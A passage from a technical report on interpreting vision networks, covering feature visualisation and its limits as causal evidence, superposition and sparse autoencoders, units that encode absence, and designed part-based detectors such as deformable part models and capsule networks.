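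Constraints make the second step false, because the program then changes the image to satisfy the constraint as well as to raise the activation. This weakens the causal argument more when the constraint contains more information about the world. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels can't add a snout, but a generator trained on photographs can produce a whole dog on a lawn even if the unit's influence on the image is slight. More lifelike pictures therefore tend to be weaker evidence about causes. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that with such generators it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the generator.

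The formula of Zhou and colleagues makes this cost exact. For any two images x and x′,

$$\frac{q(x)}{q(x')} = \frac{p(x)}{p(x')}\, e^{\beta\,[s(x) - s(x')]}$$

If both images produce the same activation, the last factor is 1 and they keep the relative probability they had among natural images. Suppose 60 per cent of dogs' heads in photographs appear against a lawn, and the lawn makes no difference to the activation. Then 60 per cent of the generated heads will also appear against a lawn. These images are a fair sample of what accompanies strong activation, but we can no longer use them to tell causes from correlates. VITAL has a similar problem, because it takes its target from photographs and relies on the relevance estimates to exclude the lawn.

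The fifth step depends on someone recognising a head. An image optimised to excite a dog detector has a geometry that no real dog could have, but viewers see snouts, eyes and fur and infer a dog. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, a philosophical commentary with the same title as the 2017 article, adds that researchers adjust their procedures until they can make sense of the pictures. So clear pictures are poor evidence that the units are easy to understand.

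Another warning in the commentary is that nobody has shown that the discarded fine patterns are absent from natural images. This is a serious worry because Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on patterns that people can't see, and the networks still classified ordinary photographs well. Removing such patterns may therefore remove part of the real cause.

Even if the first five steps hold, the sixth is too strong. The optimised image is sufficient, in this network, to make the unit fire very strongly, but the property it shows may not be what causes the unit's ordinary firing. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for a dog's face seen from the front and 7 for a furry cushion. In a collection with one such face and 50 such cushions, cushions supply 350 of the total activation of 360, yet the optimised image would still show a face. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention the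 worry that optimised images miss whatever excites a unit to only 70 per cent of its maximum, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

### What people can predict from optimised images

If an optimised image shows why a unit fires, people who see it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a photograph. Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. In their main experiment, ten people looked at nine reference images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised reference images and 92 per cent with reference photographs from ImageNet. With no reference images, they did little better than guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident with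 reference photographs than with optimised images.

A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72 per cent against 91. Experts did no better than lay people. The results also differed little between channels the researchers chose at random and ones that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially easy to interpret.

The task doesn't test knowledge of causes. If the nine reference photographs all show dogs on lawns, a person can pick the new photograph with a lawn and be right without knowing what the channel detects. Correlates help here, whereas the claimed advantage of optimised images is that they leave correlates out. Photographs can also be expected to help people make predictions about other photographs, though the researchers reply that most users want explanations of behaviour on photographs.

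In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took photographs that strongly excited a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square to keep the unit's activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. They recruited 323 crowdworkers, who had to choose the copy that the unit would respond to more. Someone who knew what the unit responded to could look for the copy in which it was still visible.

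The crowdworkers who saw optimised images chose correctly about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw no reference images. Accuracy was 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers who designed the test also took it, and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

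These results count against the claim that optimised images give people special insight into causes. They are weaker evidence that the images lack information about causes. The blurred photographs showed directly which kind of patch mattered but helped no more than the others, so people may be unable to use even good information in this task. A square of fixed size is also a crude intervention, since it often hides several things at once or only part of the one that matters. Results varied greatly between units, and people did better when the two squares had very different effects.

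Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the simpler task of choosing between two photographs to nine models and 767 units. With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent for every model. Optimised images helped less in every model tested with them. The researchers made none for vision transformers, because no method was generally accepted. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the more accurate a network was, the less its optimised images tended to help. Optimised images helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one. This fits the idea that patterns people cannot see make the images less useful, but photographs still helped much more.

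The same study also tested whether a unit's extreme responses are a guide to its ordinary ones. In the easy version of the task, participants chose between the ImageNet photographs that excited a unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced these with less extreme photographs, using the 99th percentile at the top, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images as references and dropped sharply with photographs, so extreme examples of either kind seem to be a poor guide to the rest of a unit's behaviour. Part of the drop probably occurred because the two photographs being compared now differed less in activation. A photograph at the 99th percentile also still excites the unit more than about 99 per cent of the others do, so this was hardly a test of weak firing.

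### Different routes through the network

An optimised image and a photograph can both excite a unit strongly while producing different activity in the layers before it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for such differences in InceptionV1. They used the output units, because each of these has a known class, and compared activations layer by layer for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimised image for its class. With ρ for the rank correlation between the two sets of activations, they rescaled the result as

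$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{optimised}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

The score is 1 if, in a given layer, an optimised image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers sampled ten classes, with ten optimised images for each.

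An ordinary change of dataset can't explain why optimised images score badly. A repeat of the analysis used two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, optimised images may score badly simply because they are much stranger than any photograph.

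A low similarity score in the early layers isn't very damaging, because a drawing and a photograph of a cat also differ in their edges and colours, yet both could excite a cat detector through what they have in common. Low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to patterns and parts of objects. If an optimised cat excited the detector through the usual ears and paws, its activations in those layers should look more like those of a real cat. The study didn't examine units in the middle of the network, such as 4b:409 or the curve detectors. Those units have fewer layers before them, and nobody can say in advance which photographs should count as the same class for them.

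An image could pass the check without isolating the cause. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where cows always stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it would suggest the wrong name for the unit. Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass automatically. Newer methods should therefore do better on this check because they keep close to real photographs, but that closeness also makes them worse at separating causes from correlates.

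### What a maximum reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what feature visualisation could reveal if the search worked perfectly. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every possible image, and a visualisation as a report of the highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. Someone who has this report must predict f(x) for a new image x.

One safe strategy is always to guess halfway between the two extremes. With H for the highest activation and L for the lowest, this guess can never be wrong by more than half the range:

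$$\left| f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}(H + L) \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H - L)$$

The main theorem is that no other strategy can guarantee a smaller error. For any neural network, there is another with the same highest and lowest points for which the strategy is wrong by at least half the range on some image. Knowing that the function only rises, or that it consists of straight pieces, doesn't help. A second theorem shows that no strategy is guaranteed to be right on every image even for the easier question of whether the activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

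Two made-up units show what this means for causal referents. Let h stand for how much of a dog's head outline an image contains and u for how much fur, both from 0 to 1. The activations of the units are

$$f_A = 9.9h + 0.1u, \qquad f_B = 0.1h + 9.9u$$

| Image | h | u | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outline nor fur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry dog's head | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Smooth plaster cast of the head | 1 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
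| Fur without a head | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Both units respond most strongly to a furry head and least strongly to an image with neither a head nor fur. But unit A is almost purely a head detector and unit B almost purely a fur detector. Anyone who knows only which images produce the maximum and minimum, and so guesses the same response to the plaster cast for both units, will be wrong by at least 4.9 for one of them.

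The example also bears on the causal-link argument. Gradient ascent on unit A raises h 99 times as fast as u, but if it runs long enough, both reach their limits. Everything in the finished picture did raise the activation, as the argument requires, but the picture doesn't show that fur supplies 1 per cent of unit A's activation and 99 per cent of the other unit's. Stopping early or penalising large values would leave the fur faint in unit A's picture. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such a penalty could make simple weighted sums like these recoverable, but real units aren't simple weighted sums of pixels.

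The theorems prove that every network has misleading partners, but not that training often produces them, so they don't conflict with the 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues measured. People's expectations may suit the units that training on photographs usually creates, but nobody can yet tell beforehand whether a given unit is one of those.

Geirhos and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence about which units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply its direction turned. Units whose searches turned less in the first steps tended to be the ones people had found easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and ease). A measure of straightness over the whole search showed no such relation.

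### Exploration and confirmation

Defenders of feature visualisation have never recommended relying on it alone. In the 2017 article, Olah and colleagues expected that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. They pair the optimised image with dataset examples, which can reveal a second kind of stimulus, and with the weights, which can reveal how the unit computes its response. For example, one optimised image for unit 4a:143 suggested that it detects dog heads, but a more varied set suggested fur, and photographs supported fur. The evidence that curve detectors detect curves likewise comes mostly from their responses to drawn curves and from their weights.

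In the occlusion experiment, people who saw photographs and optimised images together did no better than people who saw only one kind. This is some evidence that looking at both doesn't help, but the participants took only seconds over each answer, had no access to the weights and couldn't test pictures of their own. A researcher who sees a head in the optimised image of 4b:409 can then test the unit on pictures of a plaster cast and a patch of fur.

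The critics also recommend using feature visualisation to explore ideas rather than confirm them. Explainable Intelligent Systems compare it to exploratory analysis in psychology, where researchers may search their data freely for ideas but need a test fixed in advance to confirm one. Geirhos and colleagues give the same advice and warn outside auditors that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while keeping its behaviour on photographs practically the same.

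The remaining disagreement is about the phrase "causal link". An optimised image made with mild constraints is evidence that something in the image can activate the unit strongly. Photographs alone don't provide this evidence. It makes it less likely that unit 4b:409 merely responds to lawns or leads, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to the head, the snout or the fur, because the image contains all three.

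## Detectors with several causes and detectors of absence

Unit 4b:409 has something to do with dogs whether it detects a head, a snout or fur, since all three can belong to one dog. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 has no such common theme, as it fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it responds to a subtle resemblance between cats and cars, because images optimised to excite it show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

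### When several causes are one referent

A unit like 4e:55, which responds to several unrelated properties, is *polysemantic*. A *multifaceted* unit responds to several appearances of one thing. For example, some units in InceptionV1 respond to dogs' heads facing either left or right. The glossary of *Zoom In* treats polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones, but it helps to distinguish the two when asking what a unit refers to.

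One sign that a detector has a single cause is that a shorter description covers the whole list of things it responds to and also predicts new cases. As in the disjunction problem, the word "or" doesn't settle the question, since "head facing left or head facing right" is a disjunction too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that matches the labels "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" in photographs of birds. It may simply detect yellow, in which case it should also fire for a yellow wing. Nobody has found a shorter description of 4e:55 that covers its list and predicts new cases.

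Intermediate cases also help distinguish a detector of one kind of object from a detector with several unrelated causes. A head can turn gradually from left to right, and a detector of heads should respond to at least some of the views in between. No natural series of objects leads from a cat's face to the front of a car.

How later layers use the activation also matters. A later unit can use every firing of a head detector in the same way, but it has to combine 4e:55 with other units to separate cats from cars. Units like 4e:55 make the weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

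4e:55 has three causal referents, because adding any of the three things to an image raises the detector's activation. The disjunction of all three would list the causes accurately, but it isn't one property in any useful sense.

Some labelling methods build "or", "and" and "not" into a unit's name. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended network dissection in this way. Their program searches for the logical combination of labelled concepts that best matches the unit's active regions. With U for the unit's regions and C for those of the label, the score is

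$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|U \cap C|}{|U \cup C|}$$

A label might then read "water and not blue". Suppose that, in a set of photographs, a unit is active at 100 positions, all on water. Water covers 300 positions, 180 of them blue, and the unit is active at 10 of the blue positions and 90 of the others. "Water" scores 100/300, or 0.33, and "water and not blue" scores 90/130, or 0.69. The longer label matches the unit's activity better, but blue may have no effect on the unit, which might respond to foam that happened to be more common on the grey water. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *What is Missing?* that "not" in these labels records a lack of overlap in one collection of images and doesn't show that the concept suppresses the unit.

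### Three directions in two units

Olah and colleagues suggest that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a layer stores more detectors than it has units by using overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two units might store detectors for dogs, cars and cats. Dogs get the direction (1, 0), cars get (0, 1), and cats get (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between. A cat makes both units fire at 0.71. The first unit fires for dogs and cats and the second for cars and cats, so both are polysemantic, although each direction represents only one kind of object.

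A later unit can read a direction d from the activations x by taking the weighted sum x · d. The directions for dogs and cats interfere, because their product is 0.71 and not 0, so a dog also produces a reading of 0.71 for "cat". A bias of −0.75 and a ReLU remove this false reading:

$$r = \max(0,\ x \cdot d - 0.75)$$

| Image contains | Activations of the two units | Dog reading | Car reading | Cat reading |
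|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.71, 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dog and car | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

The method fails when a dog and a car appear together, because the strongest reading is then for a cat that isn't there. No later layer could correct this from these two units alone, because a dog with a car produces the same pair of numbers as a cat at 1.41 times the usual strength. Superposition therefore causes few errors only for things that rarely occur together, as Olah and colleagues say of cars and dogs, which share units in InceptionV1.

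A layer of 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units. Two random unit vectors in a 512-unit layer typically have a dot product of about 1/√512, or 0.04, in magnitude.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, the detectors with single referents may be directions that no unit shows by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for them. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version. It takes the d activations x of a layer, turns them into a longer list z of n numbers, and rebuilds the original activations from that list:

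$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of W_dec is one direction, and the matching entry of z gives its strength in this image. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the entries of z, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. A common variant, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

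The loss has no term for what is in the image. Suppose an SAE has found the three directions in the two-unit example and receives the activations (1, 1) from a picture of a dog and a car. It can rebuild them exactly as one unit of dog plus one of car, with a penalty of 2λ, or as 1.41 units of cat, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower when the SAE represents the picture as a cat.

Klotz and colleagues list three known failures of SAEs. One property may split across several directions, or properties that occur together may merge into one direction. In the third, called absorption, a general direction stops firing for cases that a specialised direction covers. For example, a "dog" direction might not fire for huskies because the SAE also has a "husky" direction.

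Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1 and found directions that fill the gaps between the ten curve detectors in module 3b. Olah's team had suspected that another unit in 3b, which fires for curves at two very different orientations, was polysemantic. The SAE split this unit mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with a larger sparsity coefficient λ. The double-curve direction became weaker and the two single-curve directions became stronger.

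These results support superposition, though Gorton offers them as examples, not as a systematic test. They also show that the researcher's choice of λ affects whether a layer appears to contain a double-curve detector. In another case, an SAE split a unit that detects boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary direction and a fur-specific one. The two directions may not describe the network better than the unit did, since a preference for fur could be a real part of how the network detects boundaries.

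### How often an SAE direction has one referent

Olson and colleagues compared SAE directions with the original units and with random directions, using all 40 layers of the vision model DINOv2. They relied on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy (an orca is a whale, a whale is a mammal). For each direction k they listed the ImageNet classes C_k that activate it, found the smallest WordNet category h_k that contains them all, and calculated

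$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

where L(h_k) is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. A direction that fires for three of the four classes in a category has a coverage of 0.75.

Of 491,520 SAE directions, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original units. If the units had passed at the same rate as the SAE directions, about 60 would have. Layer 36, for example, had SAE directions for whales, warships and woodwind instruments. So SAEs find category-like detectors that don't appear among the units, but only about one direction in a thousand passes. The measure is also imperfect, because a direction that fires for a single class automatically scores 1, and one stray class can greatly lower the score of an otherwise coherent direction. A curve detector would probably fail because curves aren't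 an ImageNet category.

The same researchers trained classifiers on the SAE's output to see whether it gave better accuracy than the original activations on unfamiliar kinds of images. For DINOv2, switching to the SAE's output raised accuracy from 62.2 to 63.4 per cent on pencil sketches but lowered it from 75.2 to 66.3 per cent on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions. For a ResNet, accuracy fell on every set of images. The test covers all the SAE's directions together, but it gives little reason to think that their referents are generally more stable than those of the original units.

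In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the assumption behind SAEs more directly. The hypothesis is that a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, each matching something people can understand. With d_k for the directions, it has three formal conditions:

$$n \gg d, \qquad |d_k \cdot d_l| \le \delta \ \text{ for } k \ne l, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_0 \le K \ll n$$

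The directions must far outnumber the units, any two must be nearly at right angles, and only a few (at most K) may be active at once. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that an SAE could meet all three conditions without matching any human concept.

They trained 27 SAEs, covering three SAE designs, three vision models and three collections of photographs. To score a direction, they cut images into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly excited the direction and proposed a concept. It then used the concept to predict the activations for ten new images, five that strongly excited the direction and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The average scores of the 27 SAEs ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every SAE reproduced at least 89 per cent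 of the variation in the original activations.

The monosemanticity score, a second metric, measures how similar the images that excite a direction are to each other. It never rose above 0.11 and didn't correlate with the caption-based score. At least one of the two scores, and perhaps both, must therefore be a poor measure of whether a direction has a single referent.

Low scores could also come from vague captions or a weak language model, as the paper acknowledges. Its check against human judgement involved 16 people and two directions. Human and automatic scores correlated at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). None of the 27 SAEs came close to meeting all three conditions. Those with the most distinct directions had about half of their directions active at once, and the sparsest design scored at least 0.84 out of 1 for similarity between directions. The results therefore count against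 these SAEs more than against the hypothesis.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because SAEs with largely random directions can score about as well as normally trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the directions of some SAEs close to their random starting values throughout training. On language models, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. On a test of editing the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. For vision, the researchers used SAEs on CLIP and only compared example images by eye. Some trained directions in two of the four layers looked clearer than random ones, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

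Korznikov and colleagues' test with artificial data applies to any kind of network. They made activations in 100 dimensions by adding up directions from a known set of 3,200, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, whereas a close variant found 3 of the 3,200. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, even when they exist. Korznikov and colleagues regard this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

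Klotz and colleagues came closest to testing causal referents. They first matched SAE directions to properties that people had labelled in photographs, such as a striped belly. They then used an image generator to change one property at a time. The edits produced 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, which might differ only in whether the belly was plain or striped, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. For the bird pictures, the score is

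$$T = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Δ_add is the average change in firing among the directions matched to the added property, where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. Δ_rem is the same average for the directions matched to the removed property. If the "striped" directions switch on in 40 of 100 pairs and the "plain" directions switch off in 30, with no changes the other way, T is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

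Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained SAEs and random activations, which both scored close to zero, so training produces directions that respond to the labelled properties. The monosemanticity score barely distinguished the three groups. More directions didn't always help. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 directions, but T peaked early and then dropped sharply. Larger SAEs give more chances of finding a direction that merely accompanies a property.

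Linear probes trained on the labels also matched them much better than any of the SAEs did. When the researchers allowed up to 20 directions in one SAE for each of the 312 bird properties, about half the properties used more than five. This may be because the SAE splits properties, or because the network's own divisions differ from the human labels. A recheck also suggested that roughly a tenth of the edited bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter were faulty.

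### Detectors of absence

All these methods look for things whose presence makes a detector fire. Hesse and colleagues study the opposite case, in which adding something to an image lowers a unit's activation. With f for the activation, x for the rest of the image and C for whether a concept is present (1) or not (0), a unit *encodes the absence* of the concept in the context x if

$$f([x, C = 1]) < f([x, C = 0])$$

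The wiring needs an inhibitory weight from a detector of the concept, and some other source of excitation so that there is an activation to reduce. The excitation can come from a detector of something else, from an average over the previous layer, or from a positive bias. Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with two breeds of dog, the Irish setter and the Sussex spaniel. A made-up unit for setters could work as follows, with h for how much of a setter's coat the image shows and p for how much of a spaniel's snout, both from 0 to 1:

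$$a = \max(0,\ 4h - 3p)$$

The coat alone gives an activation of 4, and the coat with a spaniel's snout gives 1.

Maximising the activation does not reveal the second half of this rule. The search increases h and keeps p at zero, so the final image shows a setter's coat and no snout, just as it would if the unit had no inhibitory weight. Photographs that strongly excite the unit do not reveal the inhibition either.

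One remedy is to search for the image that makes the unit's sum as low as possible. The sum must be measured before the ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero. For the setter unit, this search would produce spaniel snouts. Chris Olah's team made minimised images in 2017, but Hesse and colleagues were apparently the first to interpret them as showing what must be absent for a unit to activate.

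Their other remedy adapts attribution, a family of methods that assign each pixel a positive or negative share of a score. Researchers normally explain the score for "setter" using pictures of setters, which rarely contain spaniel snouts. *Non-target attribution* explains the same score using pictures of other classes. In a picture of a spaniel, the snout should receive a negative share.

To test this on networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most excited each channel in the last layer and pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner. The table gives the average activation over all channels:

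| Patch pasted in | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Taken from where the channel is most active | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Taken from where the channel is least active | 0.94 | 0.03 |

They also tested the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method marks with "not", in the channels whose labels include one. In VGG19, patches showing these concepts averaged 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches, and in ResNet-50 both averaged 0.15. The labels therefore seem to describe how concepts overlap with a channel's activations rather than what causes those activations.

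The least activating patches lowered the activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer. These proportions are less surprising than they look, because almost any unit with negative weights satisfies the definition for some pattern. The curve detector 3b:379, for example, has negative weights from detectors of opposite curves. The researchers chose each patch because it had produced a low activation in its original photograph, so the experiment mainly shows that the effect carries over to other images. They also averaged each channel over the whole image before any ReLU, so part of the drop may come from a very negative value in one corner.

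Measuring the effect on the network's answers is a stricter test. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues found the channel that mattered most in ResNet-50 and pasted in the eight patches that activated it least. The answer changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing another breed also adds evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented every activation from rising, the answer changed in 8.2 per cent of cases with the least activating patches and 3.5 per cent with random ones. Suppression therefore changes some answers, but most of the 84 per cent came from what the patches added.

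Some channels seem to separate similar classes by encoding absence. For instance, one channel that supports the class "Border Collie" is suppressed by patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. The evidence is a few examples, and the researchers hand-picked three of eight patches for each example to make it clearer. The full sets of patches for two of the channels show that they encode the absence of several different things.

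### Absence as a shortcut

A network can also rely on the absence of something irrelevant. In a public collection of skin lesion photographs, harmless lesions often appear beside colourful patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a patch to every training photograph of a harmless lesion and to none of a malignant one. A standard correction penalises the network when pixels in the patch contribute to the score for the correct class, "benign". Hesse and colleagues also penalised any contribution, positive or negative, to the score for "malignant".

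| Training | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on both scores | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The standard correction stopped the network from treating a patch as strong evidence of a harmless lesion, but the network still treated the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Adding the second penalty reduced this effect. The accuracy of 0.81, measured on images without patches, equals that of a network trained without the bias, and the paper concludes that its method removed the bias. However, the corrected network recognised only 43 per cent of malignant lesions with patches, so much of the bias remained.

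### A referent or a condition on one

For the made-up setter unit, both the coat and the snout meet this report's definition of a causal referent, since varying either one by itself can change the activation. But the absence of the snout matters only when a setter's coat is exciting the unit. In a picture of a bus, the sum is 0 and the unit stays inactive with or without a spaniel's snout. The absence of the snout is therefore more a condition on the referent than a referent in its own right.

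This answer changes when a unit's excitation comes from a bias. A unit with the rule a = max(0, 2 − 3p), for example, fires at every image without a spaniel's snout, including images of buses, so the absence of the snout is its referent. The definition of Hesse and colleagues covers both units, so researchers also have to find out where the excitation comes from.

Including every inhibitor in a unit's name would soon become absurd, as "uninfected food with no crow nearby" did for the frog. But the frog's cells may not respond to crows or infections at all, while the inhibitory weight makes the setter unit sensitive to snouts. On a theory such as Shea's, the unit could still represent simply "setter", with the inhibition as part of how it recognises one, because a spaniel's snout is good evidence that the dog isn't a setter.

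A photograph of a setter beside a spaniel can show which description fits the unit. A unit that detects setters should fire fully, while one that detects "setter and no spaniel snout" should fire weakly. The made-up unit's activation falls from 4 to 1, so the longer description correctly states what makes it fire. If the unit's role in the network is to signal setters, the weak response is also an error, because a setter is present.

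## Composite detectors, designed and learned

The made-up setter unit is a *composite detector*, a detector of a whole that takes input from detectors of its parts, in this case two earlier detectors for a coat and a snout. Engineers designed such detectors for years before anyone described them in trained networks. The designed ones are a useful comparison for the learned ones because it is fairly clear what counts as a part and how the parts combine, while in learned detectors nobody decided either.

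### Parts by design

*Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010) describes a well-known design, the deformable part model. A model of a person, for instance, has a root filter, which is a coarse template for the whole body, and six smaller part filters that work at twice the resolution. All of them are blocks of weights applied to a grid that records the strength and direction of edges. Each part also has an anchor, which is its expected position relative to the root, and a cost for moving away from it. With F_i for filter i, φ(p_i) for the edge data at its position, and dx_i and dy_i for the part's displacement from its anchor, the score is

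$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} F_i \cdot \phi(p_i)\ -\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot (dx_i,\ dy_i,\ dx_i^2,\ dy_i^2)\ +\ b$$

Filter 0 is the root, d_i holds four learned penalty weights for part i, and b is a bias. For each position of the root, the program finds the best placement of every part. Suppose the weights for a head are (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), and the head filter gives 2.5 at its anchor but 4 at a point three cells to the right and one down. The penalty for that displacement is 0.1 × 3² + 0.1 × 1² = 1, so the program uses the displaced position, which contributes 4 − 1 = 3.

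The training photographs have a box around each whole object but no labels for parts. The program first trains the root filter, then places six rectangles over the regions where that filter has its largest positive weights. It then alternates between finding the best placement of the parts in each photograph and adjusting the filters to suit those placements. A "part" is therefore a rectangle that helps in scoring the whole object. It may coincide with a head or a wheel, but the procedure does not require this.

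A composite detector can also end up detecting something its designers didn't intend. Felzenszwalb and colleagues found that the 20 highest-scoring false detections for "cat" were all boxes around only the cat's face instead of the whole animal. They explain that many training photographs showed only the face, and that one of the two alternative models for cats had become a model of cat faces.

Fidler, Boben and Leonardis (2014), in *Learning a Hierarchical Compositional Shape Vocabulary for Multi-class Object Representation*, left more of the structure to learning. Their lowest layer contains short edge fragments at six orientations. A program finds fragments that often occur in the same positions relative to each other, joins them into larger shapes, and repeats this up to the outlines of whole objects in the sixth layer. Apart from a factor that matters only at the object level, the score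 of a shape z is a product over its parts p:

$$\text{score}(z) = \prod_{p}\ \max_{z_p}\ \big[\text{score}(z_p)\, D(z_p)\big]$$

D falls from 1 towards 0 as a part moves away from its expected position. The part scores are multiplied and none can exceed 1, so a strong part can't make up for a missing one. Three parts with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a product of only 0.081, although their average is 0.63. Where a part has alternatives, such as different shapes for the back of a car, only the highest score counts. A "repulsive" part contributes one minus its score, so a handle counts against "cup" because it indicates a mug. Multiplying scores, taking the highest and subtracting from one serve as "and", "or" and "not". The designers specified these operations but left the shapes for the program to find.

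A whole can be described by more than one set of parts. Fidler and colleagues point out that a rectangle can be described as two pairs of parallel lines or as four right angles. Their program groups such descriptions together as alternatives.

Capsule networks build in a different rule, which is that the parts must agree about the whole. In the version of Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, a capsule is a group of units whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length stands for the probability that something is present, and its direction for properties such as position, size and orientation. From the vector u_i of part i, a learned matrix W_ij predicts the vector of whole j:

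$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\, u_i, \qquad s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, \hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert}$$

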